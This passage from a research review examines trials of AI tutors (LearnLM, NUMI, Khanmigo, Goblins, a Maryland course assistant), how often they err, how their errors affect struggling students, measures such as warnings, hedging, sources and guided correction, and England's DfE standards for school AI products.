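The true number of errors may also be higher than five. After the trial, the supervisors reviewed only the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count would miss any error that a supervisor approved without noticing.

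LearnLM also had an easier task than most chatbots. Its instructions included the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the right answer and the misconception that the wrong answer usually signals, so it didn't have to diagnose the mistake, something many other models do badly. A chatbot without this information would probably make far more errors.

The supervisors changed about a quarter of the drafts, usually for reasons other than accuracy. About 44% of their changes adjusted the pace, often because the student was losing patience with LearnLM's questions, and about 20% adjusted the tone or persona. One supervisor described students becoming frustrated and losing all interest in the question. Without a supervisor, some students might have stopped working, and a count of factual errors wouldn't include that harm.

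#### Whether a 0.1% error rate is low enough

*Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a post by No More Marking, a British organization that assesses pupils' writing, praises the trial but argues that even this error rate is worrying. A student who used such a tutor in every maths lesson might receive 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week, for 35 weeks a year. At the trial's exact rate of 0.14%, that student would receive about 12 errors a year.

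A student who noticed 15% of the errors would miss about 10. Whether this matters depends on what kind they are. Ten arithmetic slips would probably do little harm, but one false rule about negative numbers could cause trouble for months. The post also points out that a class has a safeguard that a private chat lacks. When a teacher makes a mistake on the board, two or three students often look puzzled and speak up, which also corrects it for the students who hadn't noticed.

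#### Results for weaker students

The main analysis adjusts for students' earlier performance but doesn't give separate results for low achievers. Weaker students probably influenced the averages heavily, because students got help only after a wrong answer and weaker students gave more of them. The platform also told LearnLM to use "brief, simple language" with students whose predicted score was below 50%. The schools varied widely in achievement, but few of their pupils spoke English as an additional language, so the results provide little evidence about students who study in a second language.

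### AI help after a mistake

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a tutor that talked to students directly. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee used NUMI, a platform the researchers had built that offered videos, practice questions and worked solutions. When each student logged in, the software randomly determined whether the platform would include an AI tutor. The tutor guided students through their mistakes without giving direct answers.

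The study also randomly assigned some students to a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. The researchers expected this rule to make the AI more useful, since a student who copied one answer from it would still have to solve the next question.

The rule alone made students practise more without clearly improving their scores a week later. In the first exercise, it added an average of 4.62 questions but only 1.23 correct answers, apparently because many students answered the extra questions incorrectly.

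Students with the AI tutor completed about one question fewer in the first exercise and spent longer on each, but they were more likely to be right on the attempt after a mistake. Among students with the mastery rule, those who also had the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the delayed test question that matched the first exercise. The two groups scored essentially the same on the corresponding question from the topic they hadn't practised.

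The 3-point gain was only marginally significant. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that it came mainly on the easiest questions, after students had used the software for one 50-minute lesson. Oreopoulos says the trial offers "at least some hints" that AI has some positive value. Everyone had the same videos and exercises, so the trial isolates what the AI tutor added, but it doesn't separate the effect of the tutor's right replies from that of any wrong ones.

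The main results aren't broken down by students' earlier achievement. Help that works after a mistake should reach weaker students most often, because they make more mistakes, but average scores can't show whether those students benefited more from it.

#### Khanmigo in remedial lessons

*One Click Away* (2026) bears more directly on struggling students. It reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in the daily remedial maths sessions of 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students randomly assigned to Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 52nd or 53rd percentile. The estimated gain from a full year of active participation was 0.14 standard deviations.

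Khanmigo may have contributed little to this. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, describes a large study of Khan Academy's maths program in which access to Khanmigo brought no improvement beyond ordinary practice on the site. The remedial trial is still fairly reassuring, since there is no sign that the whole package set these students back on average. But if students seldom talk to an AI tutor, they also meet few of its errors, and the trial is then weak evidence of how those errors would affect a student who used the tutor every day.

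### Regular practice with Goblins

Jing Liu of the University of Maryland led two studies, both released in October 2026, that had opposite results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the first, in which an Arizona school district offered 6,000 middle-school students a maths practice website called Goblins. Teachers assigned the problems, and an AI tutor helped students by text, by voice or on a virtual whiteboard.

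Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end maths test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, equates this with about three extra months of learning.

The study doesn't show that Goblins caused the difference, because nobody randomly assigned students to use it. Students who kept up with their practice may have been more motivated. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, since the district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students. If some of those students were further behind than their earlier scores suggested, the comparison would make Goblins look less effective than it was.

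About half of the students reached two problems a week, a high share for educational software, but only 6% spent half an hour or more a week on the site. Goblins also appeared to reach English learners and students with disabilities, perhaps because they could talk aloud to it and it spoke Spanish and six other languages. Their use of it isn't evidence that they learned more. The reported gain of 0.11 is for regular users in general and doesn't show how much low achievers gained.

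### The Maryland assistant

The second study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), had much worse results. The researchers randomly chose which of 30 University of Maryland instructors would add an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used course materials the instructor selected. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from science to the humanities.

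When the researchers compared sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had lower results on several measures:

- **Final grades** were 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.
- **Days active on the course website** were 0.51 standard deviations lower.
- **Participation in online activities**, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

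Across all the courses, including pairs that were only similar, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, a drop that was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

#### Results by background

The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college, as for other students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found little other evidence that the effects on learning differed between groups. First-generation students may have less help at home and know less about how universities work, but they aren't necessarily low achievers.

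High school grades are closer to what people usually mean by struggling. Students in the lowest quarter by these grades were generally more likely to use the assistant than those in the higher quarters, although not all the differences were significant. This fits the survey evidence that weaker students use AI somewhat more.

The assistant had few chances to approve wrong work, because students asked for feedback on their own work in only 0.7% of requests. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. If those reports are accurate, these users had less contact with the person best placed to correct the assistant's errors.

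#### Criticism of the study

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the results are hard to believe because few students used the assistant. Only about 15% of those with access ever opened it, and about 40% of that group had just one session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses.

This objection is serious. If the assistant harmed only the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15) to produce the average drop across all courses. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. By the same reasoning, users' participation would have had to fall by 6 standard deviations, which is practically impossible.

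If the result is real, something other than direct use must therefore explain most of it. Students may have taken the official assistant as a sign that AI was welcome and turned to ChatGPT instead. Instructors with the assistant might have set fewer online quizzes and discussions, which would lower participation for everyone. Chance is also a plausible explanation. The researchers randomly assigned instructors, not individual students, and with only about 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could shift the average.

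Bartanen also objects to calling the assistant a tutor. Instructors could choose a mode that guided students towards an answer, but at the end of term all but two had the assistant in its default mode, which answered questions directly. Liu, Sweet and colleagues acknowledge the low use and the default setting, and limit their conclusions to the assistant as the university introduced it. The study is a good reason not to expect benefits from simply adding a chatbot to a course website, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot's answers harmed anyone.

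### Whether the gap narrows or widens

Studies that do report results by starting level disagree. Potkalitsky's *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* describes a World Bank study in which students used Microsoft's Copilot in teacher-led after-school sessions. Students who started with higher scores were among those who gained most. Together with Lehmann and colleagues' result, this suggests that chatbots can widen the gap between stronger and weaker students even when everyone has the same access.

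A different design had the opposite result. AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* describes software that estimated what each student knew and chose problems of suitable difficulty. Students who used it scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam taken without devices. Beginners gained the most, and students at lower-tier schools gained more than those at elite ones. The improvement came almost entirely from greater engagement, including more time spent working and more attempts.

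These studies differ in subject, country and design, so the comparison is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that a chatbot leaves students to decide what to ask, which is hard when they don't follow the material, while adaptive software gives them a problem they can attempt.

Students with low prior knowledge can therefore gain more than others from AI in one setting and less in another. Tutor errors may contribute to this difference, but none of the studies in the table randomly varied the tutor's error rate while keeping everything else the same.

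| Study | Comparison | Main result | Results for struggling students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot or hint version against no AI; nearly 1,000 high school students | Later test 17% lower with the plain chatbot; no significant difference with the hint version | Headline results are averages only |
| The LearnLM team | Supervised AI or a teacher alone against pre-written hints; 165 students aged 13 to 15 | 93.0% corrected their mistake with supervised AI, against 65.4% with hints | Main results adjust for earlier performance but don't separate low achievers |
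| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Practice software with and without an AI tutor; more than 6,000 middle-school students | About 3 points higher on one practised question a week later, with the mastery rule | Main results are averages only |
| *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial maths sessions; 18 middle schools | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations higher over a year | All students were in remedial sessions, so the main result applies to them |
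| Goblins, as Barshay describes it | Regular users against similar students who used it less or not at all; 6,000 middle-school students, not randomized | 0.11 standard deviations higher | Reached English learners and students with disabilities; no separate gain given for low achievers |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Courses with and without an AI assistant; 2,379 undergraduates | Grades 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations lower, but only about 15% used the assistant | Loss more than twice as large for first-generation students; more use among students with low high school grades |

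## Tests of measures that help students catch errors or rely less

Schools can choose an accurate tutor, but even that tutor will make some mistakes, and many students use free chatbots that their school doesn't control. Researchers have therefore tested ways to change how students use a tutor's answers. Warnings, cautious wording and links to sources might help students notice errors. Advice on how to use the tutor, or guidance that makes students correct their own work, might make them less dependent on its answers. However, only one of the main experiments planted errors in a chatbot that people were using to learn a subject.

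### How much better detection can achieve

If a tutor gives 100 answers, a student misses 100 × *e* × (1 − *d*) errors, where *e* is the tutor's error rate and *d* is the student's detection rate.

| Per 100 answers | Errors | Noticed | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor wrong 10% of the time, student notices 15% of errors | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Student's detection rate doubles to 30% | 10 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
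| Tutor's error rate falls to 2% instead | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Doubling the detection rate removes 1.5 unnoticed errors, while cutting the error rate to 2% removes 6.8 and leaves 1.7. To reach 1.7 through detection alone, the student would have to notice 83% of the errors, far more than the 60% assumed earlier for a strong student. Cutting the error rate to 2% may be realistic, since the prompts that Liu and colleagues added to teachers' chatbots reduced incorrect content from about 10% of conversations to 2%.

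A student who catches more errors by becoming more suspicious may also reject more right answers. With the values used earlier, a right answer adds 1 unit of learning and an unnoticed error takes away 2, so noticing 1.5 more errors in 100 answers saves 3 units. Of those 100 answers, 90 are right, and rejecting three more of them, about 3%, would cancel the gain.

### Warnings

The simplest measure is a notice that the tutor can make mistakes. Nagashima and colleagues tested one in the Tokyo algebra lessons, where a cartoon fox called Maddox gave the hints. In each of seven classes, they randomly chose 12 pupils to see a pop-up message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other pupils saw one that only asked them to read Maddox's messages carefully. Each pupil saw their pop-up three times over two lessons.

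The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The groups did not differ significantly in number of mistakes or time per step.

Asking for more hints is an odd response to this warning, since the extra hints also came from Maddox. The researchers suggest that pupils may have wanted him to clarify his earlier messages, or that the warning made them more aware of their own uncertainty. The experiment can't show whether warnings help pupils catch errors, because Maddox's hints were pre-written and always right. It doesn't show an effect on learning either, because many pupils missed the post-test when classes were cancelled.

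The extra hints could even be harmful if the tutor makes mistakes. If 10% of hints are wrong and pupils notice 15% of the errors, a pupil who gets 0.75 hints per step would miss about 6.4 errors in 100 steps. At 1.09 hints per step, the pupil would have to notice about 42% of the errors to miss the same number.

Students could instead learn about errors by encountering them. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that plants errors for this purpose. Children write the settings for their own chatbot, and a separate model grades those settings for clarity, coherence and how specific their limits are. If any grade is low, the software rewrites the chatbot's reply so that it still reads well but is wrong. The children get no sign of this, and the planted errors stop once their settings are good enough.

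This gives children direct experience of mistakes written in fluent prose, but it could also teach them that clear instructions prevent errors, which isn't true of ordinary chatbots. The children who write the weakest settings also see the most false statements. In a maths lesson these might be the struggling pupils, so a teacher would need to go back over the errors with them.

### Shorter and more cautious answers

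Unlike a fixed warning, a chatbot's wording can change from one answer to the next. In a 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues tested two changes to how a chatbot worded its answers to people learning a science or maths subject.

One version gave shorter answers, and learners became better at detecting logical fallacies, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given. This may be because a gap in an argument is easier to see with less text around it. Shorter answers are probably less useful against false facts. A careful reader can find a faulty argument in the answer itself but may need a textbook to notice a false definition, and the shorter answers didn't lead learners to consult other resources more often.

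Another version of the chatbot always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners who turn away from the chatbot need another way to stay engaged. The comparison was again quasi-experimental, so differences in how learners used the chatbot may explain part of these results.

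#### Why constant uncertainty is a weak signal

A chatbot that always sounds unsure gives no clue about which of its answers are wrong. The chance that an answer is wrong, given that the chatbot hedged, is:

P(wrong | hedge) = *we* / (*we* + *r*(1 − *e*))

Here *w* is the share of wrong answers that the chatbot hedges, *r* is the share of right answers that it hedges, and *e* is its error rate. If it hedges everything, *w* and *r* are both 1 and the formula reduces to *e*. If such a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, a hedged answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as before the student saw the hedge.

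Suppose the chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and it hedges 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It then hedges 7 wrong answers and 9 right ones, so a hedged answer has a 44% chance of being wrong. The student can find 7 of the 10 errors by checking only the 16 hedged answers.

Constant hedging can still make students trust the chatbot less overall, which may be why learners adopted fewer wrong answers. But they would probably trust its right answers less too, which could explain the mixed effects on learning. For a student who has nobody else to ask, avoiding some wrong answers is not worth trusting the right ones less.

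Students who come to rely on selective hedging may stop checking the answers without a hedge, and in the example 3 of those 84 answers are still wrong. Selective hedging also works only if the chatbot tends to be less certain when it is wrong. A tutor that confidently misreads a student's work as correct will approve it without a hedge.

### Explanations, sources and confidence labels

Other experiments have tested the effects of what a chatbot shows alongside its answer. Their participants were not students taking a course, so these experiments are better evidence about how people judge answers than about how they learn.

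Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a written explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

The first two columns below show how often people agreed with Theta. The last two show how often they would answer correctly overall. The 90% column is a calculation that assumes greater accuracy would not change how people respond to Theta's right answers or its wrong ones.

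| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Overall accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Overall accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, much as they did for the tutors and lay people in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong.

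When the AI is wrong half the time, showing sources without an explanation works best. When the AI is more accurate, adding an explanation raises overall accuracy, because most of the answers that the explanation leads people to accept are right. But accuracy here is measured by quiz answers, and a student who accepts a well-explained false rule may get more than one question wrong.

#### Whether people open the sources

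Links can't help people who don't open them, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question. Since people chose whether to click, some of this difference may be due to who clicked rather than to the sources.

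Nearly two-thirds of the answers from people who had opened a source were still wrong, even though the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. A struggling student might do worse, because a textbook page can be harder to follow than the tutor's reply. The adults in Li and colleagues' statistics experiment could also consult a textbook and the web, but they reported few of the errors.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. This might help students who don't know the topic,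 since they could see that two numbers conflict without knowing which one is right. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the difference could be partly due to the questions themselves.

#### Confidence labels

A chatbot can also show how confident it is in each answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested this with 5,151 people, who each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a plant, the dose of a medicine, or the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons. The right answer to the physics question is 2 metres per second squared (4 divided by 2), but the wrong version multiplied the numbers to get 8.

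Some participants saw a high or low confidence label, some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), and others saw source icons with or without a sentence about how well the sources agreed. A control group saw only the answer. Across the groups that saw a confidence signal, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount.

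The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. The labels were therefore no more informative than constant hedging, but people still responded to them. A high-confidence label on a wrong answer made it look slightly better. If a tutor's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy, such labels could do more harm than good.

The effects were small, and Warren and colleagues measured participants' impressions, not whether they would have used the wrong answer. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust.

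People also interpret confidence figures differently. In interviews with eight AI users aged 16 to 29, some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A student who reads a label this way will check less, even when the label is only a rough estimate.

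### Guided correction after a mistake

Students need knowledge to catch a tutor's errors, so a tutor that makes them practise might protect them better in the long run. *Turning Errors into Successes* tested a tutor that guides learners to correct their own mistakes. The 400 participants were American adults who had failed a screening question about writing an equation for a fence. They were therefore beginners at the task, but had not necessarily struggled at school.

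Everyone worked through three practice problems, attempting each before receiving feedback. One problem described a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y*, 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate. The correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. One learner first wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate and then how the gate would change it. The learner removed a whole side, and the tutor asked whether the gate took up all of it. The learner then wrote the correct equation.

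The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of feedback. The scores are from a test immediately after the session, in which participants solved new, harder versions of the practice problems without help.

| Feedback | Average time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 6.8 minutes | 41% |
| Correct answer and a general explanation | 6.8 minutes | 48% |
| The same, plus an AI explanation of the learner's own mistake | 7.3 minutes | 42% |
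| AI tutor that guides with questions | 13.3 minutes | 54% |

The guiding tutor led learners to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 mistakes (64%). Learners who used it scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups combined, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). They had no clear advantage on two other test questions, one about a type of fence that the session hadn't covered and one that combined several features.

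The main drawback of guided correction is the time it takes. In the same 13 minutes, the other groups could have done about three more problems, and the experiment can't show whether those problems or guided correction would have taught students more. The researchers expect guided correction to remain better for learners with many gaps in their knowledge, but to fail when a learner can't answer even the smaller questions.

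The participants didn't seem to mind the extra time. Those with the guiding tutor found the session less frustrating than the explanation groups did. They also found it less draining, and this difference was largest for people with the lowest pre-test scores. The effect on learning did not vary significantly with prior knowledge.

#### What happens if the tutor is wrong

The learners made the mistakes in this experiment. The tutor had the correct equation and explanation for each problem, so the results don't show what effect guided correction has when the tutor is wrong.

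Guided correction could help in some cases, because a learner who has written her own equation and worked through each step can compare her work with the tutor's claims. But if the tutor had wrongly stored *x* + 2*y* = 500 as the correct answer, the same questions could lead her away from the right equation. She might believe the wrong one more firmly because she seemed to have worked it out herself. Guided correction therefore still requires the tutor's stored answer to be accurate.

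#### Getting students to take part

Adults paid for a short online session will usually answer a tutor's questions, but students doing homework may not. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined 9,490 chats from tests of AI tutors and from real use. In real use, students followed the tutors' guidance much less than is assumed in the tests, and often just rephrased their request or asked more directly for what they wanted. The researchers argue that this isn't always bad for learning, since a student may have a reasonable goal that the tutor's questions don't serve.

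Khanmigo had a similar problem in the remedial maths trial. According to *Turning Errors into Successes*, students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khanmigo waited for students to ask, whereas the guiding tutor in the fence experiment opened a chat after every answer. Opening a chat automatically would bring help to struggling students who don't ask for it, but it would also expose them to more of the tutor's errors.

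### Telling students how to use the tutor

In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested advice on using a chatbot well, a measure that costs almost nothing. The two randomized trials took place in an econometrics course (statistics for economic data) at a selective Chilean university. Students could use a version of ChatGPT that Gallegos had set up with course materials.

Before the midterm, a third of the students received emails encouraging them to use the assistant. The share who reported using it rose by about 11 percentage points, but midterm grades didn't improve significantly.

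Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly assigned about half of the students to receive advice on how to use it. They got three emails in the last two days, each with a prompt to paste into the assistant:

- **Tutoring.** The assistant should ask diagnostic questions and guide the student step by step without giving the final answer.
- **Practice.** It should write five exam-style questions without solutions, then correct the student's answers.
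- **Verification.** It should solve an exercise, list two mistakes a student might make, check that the result has a sensible sign and size, and point out any part that could be wrong.

Among the 289 students in the analysis, those assigned to receive this advice scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the final exam, and their pass rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the other group's 65%. Some of the weaker students probably benefited, because only students near the pass mark can move from failing to passing.

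For business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from questions that required written reasoning. Their multiple-choice scores didn't change significantly.

The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. About 40% of the students in the advice group reported never using the assistant. If only the users benefited, they would have gained about 0.37 standard deviations (0.22 / 0.60), which is a lot for advice that arrived two days before an exam. The prompts also named topics, such as the Gauss–Markov assumptions and probit models, and came from the team that coordinated the course, so some students may have taken them as a hint about what to revise.

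The trial doesn't show whether the advice helped students catch errors, because Gallegos didn't record the assistant's mistakes or test the verification email separately. The verification prompt also has the assistant check its own work, and a student who knows little econometrics can't easily tell whether that check is reliable.

### When to give access and when to call a teacher

Stevens News reports that Li suggests holding chatbots back until students know the basics, but her experiment didn't test this. A school could test it by giving some classes access to a chatbot in the first week of a topic and others in the third, then comparing their results on a test taken without the chatbot.

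Requiring students to attempt a problem before getting any help is easier to build into software. Everyone in the fence experiment had to make an attempt first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the requirement contributed. The requirement should make copying harder and give students an answer to compare with the tutor's. But it doesn't protect them when the tutor approves a wrong attempt, as happened to the students with the unreliable autograder.

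#### Passing a student to a teacher

An AI tutor could also send students to a teacher when they get stuck. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) describes a study in which an AI tutor was less effective than human teachers and had trouble giving high-quality feedback. This result is a reason to keep a teacher available, especially as the British government plans to introduce AI tutors for disadvantaged students. Neither this study nor the other experiments described here tested handing students over to a teacher.

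The practical difficulty is that many students would need help. In the fence experiment, the 99 people with the guiding tutor left 75 mistakes unresolved. At that rate, a class of 30 beginners would produce about 23 requests for the teacher in 13 minutes. A teacher could instead look at a list of unresolved problems after the lesson and go over the most common ones with the whole class.

A rule that sends stuck students to a teacher would also miss many tutor errors, because a student whose wrong answer the tutor has approved doesn't look stuck and moves on to the next problem. To catch those cases, someone has to check a sample of the work that the tutor marked correct. Having a teacher approve every message would catch more errors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the typical edit changed only 59 characters, but the supervisors had to read every draft to find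 the ones that needed editing.

### What official standards require of school products

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated in January 2026, cover AI products in England's schools and colleges and include a section on cognitive development that deals with students who let the AI do their work. The standards say that products should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. A product should begin with hints or partial steps and ask students to attempt a first step or explain what they understand. It should show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking for them.

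These rules fit the evidence that a chatbot that gives students answers can reduce learning. They may suit beginners less well, because worked examples tend to help learners with little prior knowledge. A struggling student who doesn't know how to start might learn more from one complete example than from several hints. The standards allow exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing what students already know.

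Under the standards, products should also avoid phrases such as "I think" and "You can trust me", and generally avoid names or characters that suggest a person. These rules could affect how readily students believe a tutor, and they are sensible given that people agreed with wrong answers more often when a chatbot was warm towards them. A tutor can still say that a step may be wrong without presenting itself as a person with doubts.

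The standards cover accuracy in less detail. Suppliers should test each new version with a realistic range of users, and the product should "consistently perform as intended", but the testing section sets no limit on how often a tutor may be wrong. A tutor could follow all the rules on hints and attempts and still approve a large share of students' wrong steps. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government set out further proposals, which also cover AI tutoring tools.
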